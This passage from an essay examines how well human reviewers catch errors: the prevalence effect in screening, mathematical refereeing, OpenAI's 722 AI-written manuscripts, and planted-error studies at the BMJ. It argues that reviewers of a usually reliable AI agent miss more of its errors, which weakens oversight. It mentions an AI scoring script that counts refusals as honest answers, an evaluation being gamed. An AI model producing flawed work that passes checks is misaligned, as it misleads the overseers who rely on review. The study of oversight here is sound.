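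The strongest evidence against such time limits comes from breast screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed decisions by 360 experts on the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. It tracked how each expert's decisions changed as they read more women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Cancer detection did not fall significantly over 200 women, which took most experts more than two hours. False alarms became less common, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman. The experts also worked faster, with the average time per woman falling from 74 seconds to 55.

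In half of the trial, two experts read the same list in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain this pattern. But the estimate for cancer detection is less precise than the huge sample suggests, because cancers are rare. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women. Compounded over 200 women, that is a drop of about 8%, with a confidence interval from about a 21% drop to a 3% rise. Detection therefore didn't collapse, though it may have declined modestly.

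In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, the number of cancers detected fell by 5% and false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases of a session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers in both countries adopted a stricter threshold for flagging a case, and that this reduced detection more in Norway because readers there started from a different threshold.

Being able to set one's own pace seems to matter. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes laboratory studies in which detection declined, with the largest drop when radiologists read 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each. Similarly, airport screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as screeners who stopped after 20 minutes, but detection declined when the workload was high.

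### Rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial baggage images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did.

Mackworth's skips vanished after a moment, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work the image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. People miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they want.

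They don't use that time, though. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target. A stricter threshold can be quite rational. With the formulas above, a reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible should set

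*c* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

where *p* is the share of passages that contain an error. The next table applies this rule to the fresh reviewer, with *d′* = 2.

| Passages with an error | Threshold *c* | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling errors from sound work in every row. When errors are rare, most suspicions are wrong, so a reviewer who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad will dismiss nearly all of them. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 1% error rate would be zero. A team can therefore change what a reviewer reports by changing how it treats false alarms, and a reviewer who gets complaints about every unfounded objection will learn to stay quiet.

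Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though such figures also reflect how hard the targets are to see. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in a search for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

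The effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display a person had not yet looked at. The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, but it came back when people also had to decide whether that item was a target. A referee who had to name the weakest step in every proof might likewise pick the faulty step and then decide that it was fine.

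Inserted test cases work better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 test displays and told the students afterwards whether each had contained a T. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They spent about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 before deciding that a display had no T.

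Later experiments in the same paper showed a limit to this benefit. When students had to look for both T and O, the test displays helped most with whichever letter they contained more often. Students looked more readily at items that resembled the frequent letter, but did not inspect more items. The test displays worked because they made targets seem more common, not because of the feedback. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. However, in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases were no more effective than having a second person read the images.

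### Work from a machine that is usually right

When an AI agent makes few mistakes, its reviewer is searching for rare targets. Suppose errors fall from 50% of passages to 1% as the agent improves, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. Out of 1,000 passages, the reviewer used to miss 50 of 500 errors and now misses 4 of 10. Fewer errors get through in total, unless the improved agent also produces more than 12.5 times as much work.

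The reviewer now catches 60% of the errors instead of 90%. Anyone who still relied on the 90% figure would overestimate how much protection review gives. Seeded-error experiments can lead to the same mistake, because researchers usually plant errors far more densely than they expect to find them in good work. In Fregnan's experiment on file order, for example, each change of about 250 lines contained two planted defects.

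Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It depends on knowing that a machine did the work and trusting it, whereas the prevalence effect can occur even when a person examines every item and has no idea who or what produced it. Checking a reliable machine less often can be a sensible use of time, but it becomes a bias when a reviewer checks less than the machine's record justifies, or relies on a record from easy tasks when judging a hard one.

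The two problems probably reinforce each other. The National Academies chapter describes how automation turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, who must notice when a normally reliable system fails. Their experience then affects what they notice. In several experiments, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of the signal rate in the test. A reviewer who has read fifty sound reports from one agent may therefore expect few errors in the next, even if it comes from a new version of the agent that makes more mistakes.

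### Code and proofs compared with clocks and scans

There is a good case that the vigilance decrement hardly applies to technical reading. A bug stays on the page, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. Laboratory tasks with the clearest loss of sensitivity present something new at least every 2.5 seconds, while a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour spends 18 seconds on each. The reviewer can also stop, go back or take a walk, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that people stay more vigilant when they control the pace and when the task is varied and engaging.

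*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) goes further and argues that the classic decrement results from forcing people to monitor something. On that view, a mathematician absorbed in a proof has little in common with Mackworth's observers. The mammogram readers, who chose when to rest and cared about the result, fit this argument well. So do older experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

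Hemmerich and colleagues reply to Hancock that drivers of automated cars also become worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic settings. Some checking of AI output may be more like supervising an automated car than reading an absorbing proof. If an agent delivers reports all day and the reviewer has to clear the queue, the reviewer no longer sets the pace, and the fortieth report on the same kind of experiment may not be very interesting. Checking a proof also requires memory, because the reader may have to compare a step with a definition from twenty pages earlier. The reader can turn back to the definition, but has to notice the need to do so.

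The effects of haste apply more directly to code review, since the course data show that faster readers detect a smaller share of defects. The mammogram readers spent a quarter less time per case by the end of a long session. If a developer who began at 200 lines an hour sped up by as much, Paulk's regressions would predict a detection rate 2.5 to 5 percentage points lower. This small loss would add to any effect of tiredness.

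The prevalence effect doesn't depend on brief signals or an imposed pace, so it is the most likely to apply to reviewers. However, a code reviewer isn't looking for one known shape. A reader who follows every step of a proof to understand it also can't stop early the way someone searching a suitcase can, though a reader who skims can.

It is also unclear how rare errors in code seem to a reviewer. With 20 defects per thousand lines, at most 2% of lines are faulty, which is at the bottom of the 2% to 5% range that Grier (2003) gives for signals in laboratory vigilance tests. But reviewers at Cisco found at least one defect in 39% of the sampled changes. If reviewers' expectations depend on how often a whole change is faulty, errors in human code are fairly common, and the effect of rarity would become serious only with an agent whose changes are nearly always free of defects.

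Of the three mechanisms, only haste has had much direct testing in technical reading. The evidence on fatigue is mainly Fagan's observation that teams tire after two hours and SmartBear's advice to stop sooner. The file-order experiment found that reviewers missed more at the end of a change, but they also spent less time there, so tiredness may not be the reason. None of these studies varied how common the defects were, which a test of the prevalence effect would require.

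A team could still use the airports' method and plant errors in agents' reports to keep reviewers alert. If Becker's results carry over, the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. The team could imitate familiar faults, such as a scoring script that counts refusals as honest answers, but imitating mistakes that human researchers seldom make is much harder, because the team may not know what they look like until someone finds one.

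## What referees of mathematics papers check

Referees, the experts who check papers for a journal, seldom read a mathematical proof line by line, and the studies of their work don't measure what share of the errors they find. A proof should still be easier to check than an experiment, because everything the referee needs is, at least in principle, on the page.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) gives the fullest account of what referees check. It draws on interviews with 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and on 100 detailed referee reports.

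### One referee and a long wait

Most mathematics journals ask a single referee to check a paper. Checking takes so much effort that the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed thought it wasteful to have two people do it. Editors ask for more reports mainly at top journals, for especially important results, or when a paper combines several subfields. Top journals also tend to have senior mathematicians first give quick opinions on whether the result matters, and if those are favourable, a younger mathematician checks the proof. There can be very few suitable referees, and one interviewee said that for some papers, perhaps five people in the world could follow every detail.

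Interviewees said refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average. Many had sometimes spent far longer, such as 50 hours on one paper. One remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks.

Journals allow much more time than that. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 editors for *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*. The 13 who replied gave referees about 14 weeks on average for a 20-page paper. The London Mathematical Society expects refereeing to take around two months but says that conscientious referees often take several times as long (quoted in Löwe, 2022, *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*). Ten hours is less than 2% of the working time in 14 weeks, so most of the delay comes from papers waiting until the referee is free.

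None of these studies recorded how many pages referees read in an hour, but a few figures allow rough estimates. Thomas Hales, quoted by Geist and colleagues, thought it would take at least a year to work through a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren. At the other extreme, the mathematician Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go*, estimates that one person could generate two minor papers with AI in a day and read them well enough that any remaining errors would be subtle.

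| Reader | Material | Time | Pages an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical referee in Greiffenhagen's interviews | 20 pages (assumed) | 8–10 hours | 2–2.5 |
| Referee, as the editors in Geist's survey expected | 20 pages (assumed) | 5–80 hours | 0.25–4 |
| Hales on Almgren's proof | 1,728 pages | At least a year (2,000 hours) | At most 0.9 |
| Craven on AI-written papers in a familiar field | 40 pages (assumed) | One eight-hour day | 5 or more |

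The fastest of these rates is twenty times the slowest. Some of the difference comes from the difficulty of the mathematics, but much of it depends on how many steps the reader decides to verify.

### How referees choose what to verify

Editors don't agree on how much a referee should check. In Geist's survey, six editors wanted referees to check every proof in detail, and five wanted them to check some. One of the six added that, realistically, they were happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors thought that 52% of referees checked correctness well, with averages of 61% at top journals and 43% at middle-ranking ones. These percentages are the impressions of at most 13 people, and an editor who thinks a referee did well doesn't know which errors the referee missed.

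According to Greiffenhagen, referees usually begin by working out the structure of the argument, then look for the few steps that the whole argument depends on. An expert who has tried to solve the same problem often knows where the difficulty must lie, and one interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 for this reason. Steps that look routine get much less attention. Another interviewee, who had recently refereed a 34-page paper, read the first part carefully and believed the second because it was plausible.

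Referees slow down when something looks wrong. A result may seem too strong for the method, or a small lemma (an intermediate result) may conflict with what the referee knows from other papers. A sudden drop in detail can also suggest that the author was unsure of a step.

Referees also consider the author's reputation, checking less when a well-known mathematician writes about a familiar subject and more when the author is a recent graduate or an expert new to the field. Many editors thought this was a sensible use of scarce time. They all held that the author, who knows the work best, is mainly responsible for its correctness.

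Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates the result. More often they find a gap, a step that they cannot follow. Usually the author can fill it with a fuller explanation, but sometimes the attempt exposes an error and the author withdraws the paper. In a few cases, neither the referee nor the author can settle the matter. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that both believed was wrong, and they still hadn't found the mistake.

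Refereeing a written proof is less clear-cut than proving a theorem, because every written proof leaves out some steps and the referee has to judge whether they are sound.

### Whether one referee is enough

Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found much the same habits. According to Greiffenhagen's summary, referees compared the results with what they already knew and checked in detail only the ones that looked surprising or suspicious.

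These habits are a reason to use a single referee. If experts in a field agree on where a proof is likely to fail, a second referee will mostly reread the steps that the first one read. Mathematicians who later use the result can still find errors that the referee missed. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that this is how people usually discover mistakes, and that the person who finds one is often the author. Many thought that an error in a paper nobody uses does little harm.

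Careful refereeing found a fundamental flaw in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, had missed the flaw when he listened to Wiles lecture on the proof. As a referee, he regularly emailed questions to Wiles, who answered them easily until one exposed the flaw. But this was an exceptionally famous result, and two of its referees spent a whole summer on it, whereas an ordinary paper gets a day or two.

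Many other errors have got past referees and editors. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, published in 1879, was also wrong. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a fatal mistake in their own paper while correcting the final page proofs for a leading journal, after the referee had missed it. Another described a doctoral student whose results relied on a published paper that contained an error, so waiting for users to find mistakes can harm the people who rely on the work.

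Like other field records, these cases can't give a detection rate. Comparing two referees' verdicts on the same paper might seem to offer a way round this. Geist and colleagues tried it with conference papers, since a journal's single referee has nobody to agree with. They used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*F* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

where *F* is how often two referees agree and *E* is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.78 at a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science. It averaged 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences.

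The kappa of 0.78 doesn't mean that mathematical referees catch 78% of flawed papers. Kappa would be close to the detection rate under ideal conditions. For example, if 10% of papers have a fatal flaw, each referee independently catches half of the flawed papers, and referees reject papers for no other reason, kappa is 0.47. But Löwe shows that the detection rate can't be calculated this way from real verdicts, because referees also reject papers for being dull or unoriginal. Two referees who could spot every flaw might still disagree about whether a correct theorem was worth publishing.

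Löwe lists several studies that cast doubt on the common belief among mathematicians that they would eventually agree about whether a proof is correct if they discussed it for long enough. In one study, Inglis and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a proposed proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who accepted the proof usually kept their view even after seeing another mathematician's reason for rejecting it. If experts can disagree about elementary calculus, whether a harder paper is accepted may depend on which expert the editor asks.

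A single referee is probably enough for a result that many people will go on to use. The case for having only one is weaker if nobody will read the proof closely afterwards, or if someone has to rely on the result straight away.

### The proof of the Kepler conjecture

Sometimes even a large panel of referees cannot finish checking a proof. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with many computer calculations.

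The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most respected journals, gave Hales's proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either.

The journal published it anyway in 2005. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the journal's conditions for publishing exceptionally important proofs that rely on a computer. Referees must check the human part in the usual way, and an interested reader must be able to check that the code does essentially what the authors claim. Under this policy, the journal can publish a proof even if the referees have not verified every calculation.

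The panel's 99% expressed its confidence, and there is no record of similar panels to show how often such confidence is justified. Hales wanted more certainty and led a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a computer could check each step. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the project took more than a decade and ended in 2014.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Kepler referees had one proof to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on open mathematical problems, in 372 groups of results. The model that wrote them had begun training less than six weeks earlier, on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

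OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, write that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

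Each group of results has about two manuscripts. If a referee spent eight to ten hours on each manuscript, a typical group would take 15 to 19 hours to check. The whole release would take roughly 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person with expertise in every field involved.

This is probably an underestimate, because some of the manuscripts are very long. One of the most important, a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, would take 80 to 100 hours at a typical referee's pace. (The zeta function governs how the prime numbers are spaced.)

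OpenAI announced that it had supplied computer-checkable formal proofs for many of the results, but gave no number. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give OpenAI's figure as 162 machine-verified papers, while Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the release came with a complete formal proof. These figures roughly agree if the 42% refers to the 372 problems, which makes about 156, but not if it refers to the 722 manuscripts, since 162 is only 22% of those.

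*What the Machine Invented* (2026) found a similar share in a sample of 38 groups, 19 of which had a main result labelled as having a formal proof. That count was based on reading labels and files, and nobody ran the proofs for it. On any of these figures, at least half of the groups had no complete formal proof of their main result when OpenAI released the results.

It is even harder to tell how many people have read the manuscripts, because neither OpenAI nor these reports give a number. TechSpot wrote a day after the release that mathematicians had begun reviewing them. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that no one had yet confirmed that the formal versions of the problems matched the originals. They were less worried about the zeta function result, whose formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Someone outside OpenAI had also already rerun that check.

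Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Two others used a construction that depended on that argument, so OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. By 10 October, another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

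That makes 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is almost certainly higher, because the count covers only the problems that somebody had found, and four days is too short for ordinary refereeing. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found significant mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, and human experts confirmed them. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. Each of the eleven claimed progress on a central problem, so they may have been more difficult than most of the release.

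Referees' usual shortcuts may also work less well on manuscripts written by AI models. A new model has no track record to show in which fields its work is reliable and in which it is careless. It may also write every step with the same fluency, so that referees can't spot a doubtful passage by a drop in detail. Referees also tend to skip routine calculations, where a sign error can easily occur.

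### Limited attention and computer-checked proofs

DeMillo and Lipton object to the release because human attention is limited. They made a similar argument with Alan Perlis in 1979, against plans to prove computer programs correct by formal methods. They argued that a theorem becomes trustworthy when mathematicians read it, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work. This takes many hours from people who understand the subject.

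Producing a proof with AI now takes almost no effort, but checking and understanding one still takes a lot. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that there will be too many manuscripts for mathematicians to separate the good ones from the bad. They also object that OpenAI decides how much to publish while unpaid mathematicians have to sort through it.

The supply of referees was already strained before the October release. Craven reports that the number of new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, an increase of 56%. The number of qualified referees did not keep pace. It could shrink, because editors may stop asking mathematicians who produce papers in bulk with AI. Many people referee because they want others to referee their own papers, but an AI system that writes papers doesn't referee any in return. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*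 (2026), Terence Tao likewise expects AI-written proofs to overwhelm the volunteer refereeing system, even if the proofs are correct and well written.

One reply is that a computer-checked proof doesn't need a referee to confirm that it is correct. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, such a proof can be wrong only if it uses unproved assumptions or the checking program is wrong. If so, the sign error in October could not have survived in a fully formal proof. Length would also matter much less, because the computer checks routine steps as thoroughly as difficult ones, and routine checking is what the Kepler referees gave up on.

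DeMillo and Lipton answer that the checking program may have faults, and that a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Confirming this takes much less reading than refereeing does. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that the statements made up only 0.26% of the formal text in an earlier OpenAI release of ten results. But the reader has to know both the mathematics and the formal language, and few people know both.

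The two sides also disagree about what refereeing is for. DeMillo and Lipton argue that even a correct proof is useless if nobody can read it, because mathematicians learn nothing from it that they could apply elsewhere. This is a serious objection if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but it matters less to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, for example to decide whether an algorithm is safe to use.

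For the October release, however, the reply covers less than half of the results. Someone still needs to read the arguments for the others. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised work is hard to establish without expert review.

Experts can respond quickly when a single result interests them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. According to Kallel and El Louadi, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof the same day, having checked it themselves. Experts can't check hundreds of results this quickly when they arrive together, so most will depend on later mathematicians finding mistakes as they use the results, which is slower.

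That safeguard fails if later users don't check the results they build on. One manuscript in the October release answers Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, a long-standing question about whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release that no one had confirmed. A referee who checked all 62 pages and found no mistake would still not know whether the theorem was true.

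## How many errors scientific peer reviewers find

The studies of mathematical refereeing give no detection rate, but medical journals have measured one by deliberately inserting errors into papers and counting how many their reviewers found. Medical papers are also more like alignment research than proofs are, because a reviewer of a medical trial, like a reviewer of the honesty experiment, reads an account of what the researchers did and usually has to trust the raw data.

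### Planted errors at the BMJ

The most detailed of these experiments took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and mainly tested whether training improves reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published papers, all describing randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. Reviewers had three weeks for each paper and knew it was part of a study. Some came across the published originals. A few of these reviewers then assumed the work must be sound, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and searched harder.

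*Keep calm and carry on* reports that 607 reviewers took part and that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%), according to Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. Those who left after the first paper had found 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. The loss of weaker reviewers explains most of the difference between the first two averages, so the rise isn't good evidence that practice helps.

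Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in the procedure for assigning people to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. So many reviewers may have checked randomisation because it is a standard topic in courses on medical trials. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

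Reviewers varied widely in the number of errors they found, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. The extra spread must come from differences in skill or effort, so an editor who relies on one report can't assume it is close to the average.

Training helped reviewers find more errors for a while. On the next paper, reviewers who had attended a full-day workshop found an average of 2.96 major errors, those who had worked through a training package at home found 3.14, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. Six months later, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Schroter and colleagues call the effect slight, and even the trained reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical research, reviewed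 ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

### Earlier trials and unplanted errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed the number of weaknesses they found.

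For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment and put ten major and thirteen minor errors in it. They sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

Mistakes that nobody planted can be even harder to find. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published report on stem cells for heart failure. The report contained at least 39 discrepancies, or pairs of statements that can't both be true. For example, one table reported a share of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient counts for 0.5%. Another table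 gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3.

Readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of them found none. Half of the readers were medical students, but the median number found by the others was also zero. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time of 20 minutes on the task found only 11.5%. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

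Part of the explanation is that many readers didn't do what the researchers asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30% described searching for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Many had compared the treatment groups or looked for possible conclusions, as they would with any paper. Someone reading a table to learn whether a treatment worked has no reason to calculate the difference between 1,539 and 1,546.

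| Material | Errors in it | Average found per person | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* paper, 1998 trial | 8 planted | 2 | 25% |
| Fictitious migraine trial | 10 major, planted | About 3 | About one-third |
| *BMJ* training trial, first paper | 9 major, planted | 2.58 | 29% |
| *BMJ* training trial, second paper | 9 major, planted | 2.71 | 30% |
| *BMJ* training trial, third paper | 9 major, planted | 3.0 | 33% |
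| Stem-cell report | At least 39, not planted | 1.8 | 4.7% |

The number of errors found per person varies much less than the detection rate. This may be a coincidence, because the tasks were so different. But if reviewers usually write down two or three serious objections and then stop, they will find 25% of the errors in a paper with eight and about 5% in a paper with 39. The detection rate would then depend partly on how many errors the experimenter planted.

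### Reviewers who stop after the first fatal flaws

At least one reviewer did that. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described reviewing a paper for the *BMJ* without knowing it was part of an experiment. Greenhalgh told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but they never asked. The paper had eight planted errors, so this was probably the 1998 trial, in which some reviewers didn't know they were taking part in a study.

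In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers in the *BMJ* trial may have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper. If this were the main reason for the low counts, reviewers who recommended rejection should have found fewer errors than the others.

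Reviewers who list more flaws are more likely to reject a paper, so this comparison doesn't rule out that some rejecters stopped listing errors early. It does show that stopping early can't explain the errors the other reviewers missed. If all the rejecters in Baxt's trial had noticed twice as many major errors as they listed, or 78%, the average for all reviewers would rise from about 34% to 57%. Reviewers would still have missed more than 40% of the major errors on average.

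Greenhalgh's reply is stronger if the aim is a correct verdict, because an editor who wants to keep bad papers out doesn't need a complete list of their faults. All three papers in the *BMJ* trial deserved rejection, and about three-quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second and third.

However, those verdicts depended on how many major errors the papers contained. A reviewer with a 29% chance of catching any one major error has up to a 95% chance of catching at least one if the paper has nine, but only a 29% chance if it has one. Most work that competent researchers or good AI agents submit will be closer to having one major error than nine. A complete list of errors also matters when someone intends to repair the work and use it. If a reviewer reports three of nine errors, an author who fixes those three will resubmit a paper with six.

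Greenhalgh also objected that the *BMJ* treated reviewing as spotting errors when much of it is interpretation and judgement. For example, the referees of Cole and colleagues' paper pointed out that one group of problems in the stem-cell report did not meet the paper's own definition of a discrepancy, and that it was unfair to expect readers to report them. Cole and colleagues then removed most of those problems from the count. An experimenter could hardly have planted a flaw like that in advance, and reviewers in a trial of planted errors get no credit for noticing one.

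### Hours per review

Scientific reviewers usually spend a few hours on a paper. *How to peer review a manuscript* (Moher, 2025) cites a survey in which 234 reviewers for the *American Journal of Public Health* spent a median of 2.4 hours on each review. Science News' *Peer review* says a paper may take five hours or more. Mathematical referees reported spending eight to ten hours.

In a few hours, a reviewer can do little more than read a paper for plausibility. The detection rates from the medical trials are therefore weak evidence of what the same reviewers could find with the data and a free week.

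*What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review* (Black and colleagues, 1998) found that the quality of reviews for the *BMJ* increased with the time spent on them, up to three hours but not beyond. The researchers measured quality by ratings, which reflect things such as how well a report discusses the methods and how constructive it is, so the result does not show a limit on how many errors a reviewer can find. A reviewer who spends a fourth hour recalculating a table and finds nothing wrong will write much the same report as before. Some reviews may also take longer because the paper is confusing, which would hide some of the benefit of the extra time.

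Reviewers who spend more time also find only slightly more errors, if any. In the stem-cell study, time spent and discrepancies found had a rank correlation of 0.22, and most readers spent between 15 and 30 minutes. In the *BMJ* training trial, reviewers spent less time on the third paper than on the first two and found slightly more errors in it, though that paper's errors may have been easier to find. Neither study assigned reviewing times, so neither can separate the effect of time from differences between people or papers.

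Experience doesn't make up for short reviews. A study by Michael Callaham, the editor of an emergency medicine journal, found that reviewers get worse over the years and differ mainly in how fast they decline, according to Science News. In the stem-cell study, people with more publications did slightly better (correlation 0.13).

### Papers per reviewer

If a reviewer has a fixed number of hours, each extra paper leaves less time for the others. Someone with 15 hours can spend five on each of three papers, three on each of five, or two and a half on each of six. If review quality does level off at three hours per paper, going from three papers to five would not make the reviews worse, but adding a sixth would. The right limit on papers per reviewer therefore depends on how much time people are willing to give, which organisers rarely control.

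Reviewing loads in some fields are well above this. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 120 researchers and estimated that each had written 25 to 32 reviews in the past year, about two-thirds of them for conferences. Only four called their load low. At 2.4 to 5 hours per review, that many reviews would take 60 to 160 hours a year.

*Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process* (2019) describes a 2018 search through hundreds of old machine learning conference reviews for good examples to put in a guide. Thorough ones were surprisingly hard to find. Submissions to three leading conferences had grown by 47%, 50% and almost 100% in a single year, and the paper suggests this growth had probably made reviews worse, because conferences had come to rely on less experienced reviewers. However, it covers only reviews at busy conferences and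 does not compare them with reviews by people who had fewer papers to review.

*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that the flood of submissions leads almost predictably to less attention per paper, hurried decisions and more variable reviews. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from how people behave under pressure and doesn't measure how review quality changes with load.

One smaller conference, Learning on Graphs, kept nearly all its reviewers to three papers or fewer. In *Evaluating the "Learning on Graphs" Conference Experience* (2023), more than half of them said their load was lighter than at other conferences. They were moderately satisfied and found the experience comparable to more established conferences. The organisers saw this as a good reason to keep loads low, but satisfied reviewers don't necessarily find more errors.

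Comparing lightly and heavily loaded reviewers within such a conference wouldn't show how load affects review quality either. The few people who received up to five papers at Learning on Graphs were experts and emergency reviewers. If experts wrote better reports than everyone else, a heavy load might appear to improve reviewing.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent offices provide a better test because they set how long their reviewers should take. A US patent examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions and decides whether the claims deserve a patent. According to Frakes and Wasserman, this takes 19 hours on average, several times as long as a typical journal review. Examiners get less time with each promotion because the office expects senior examiners to work faster.

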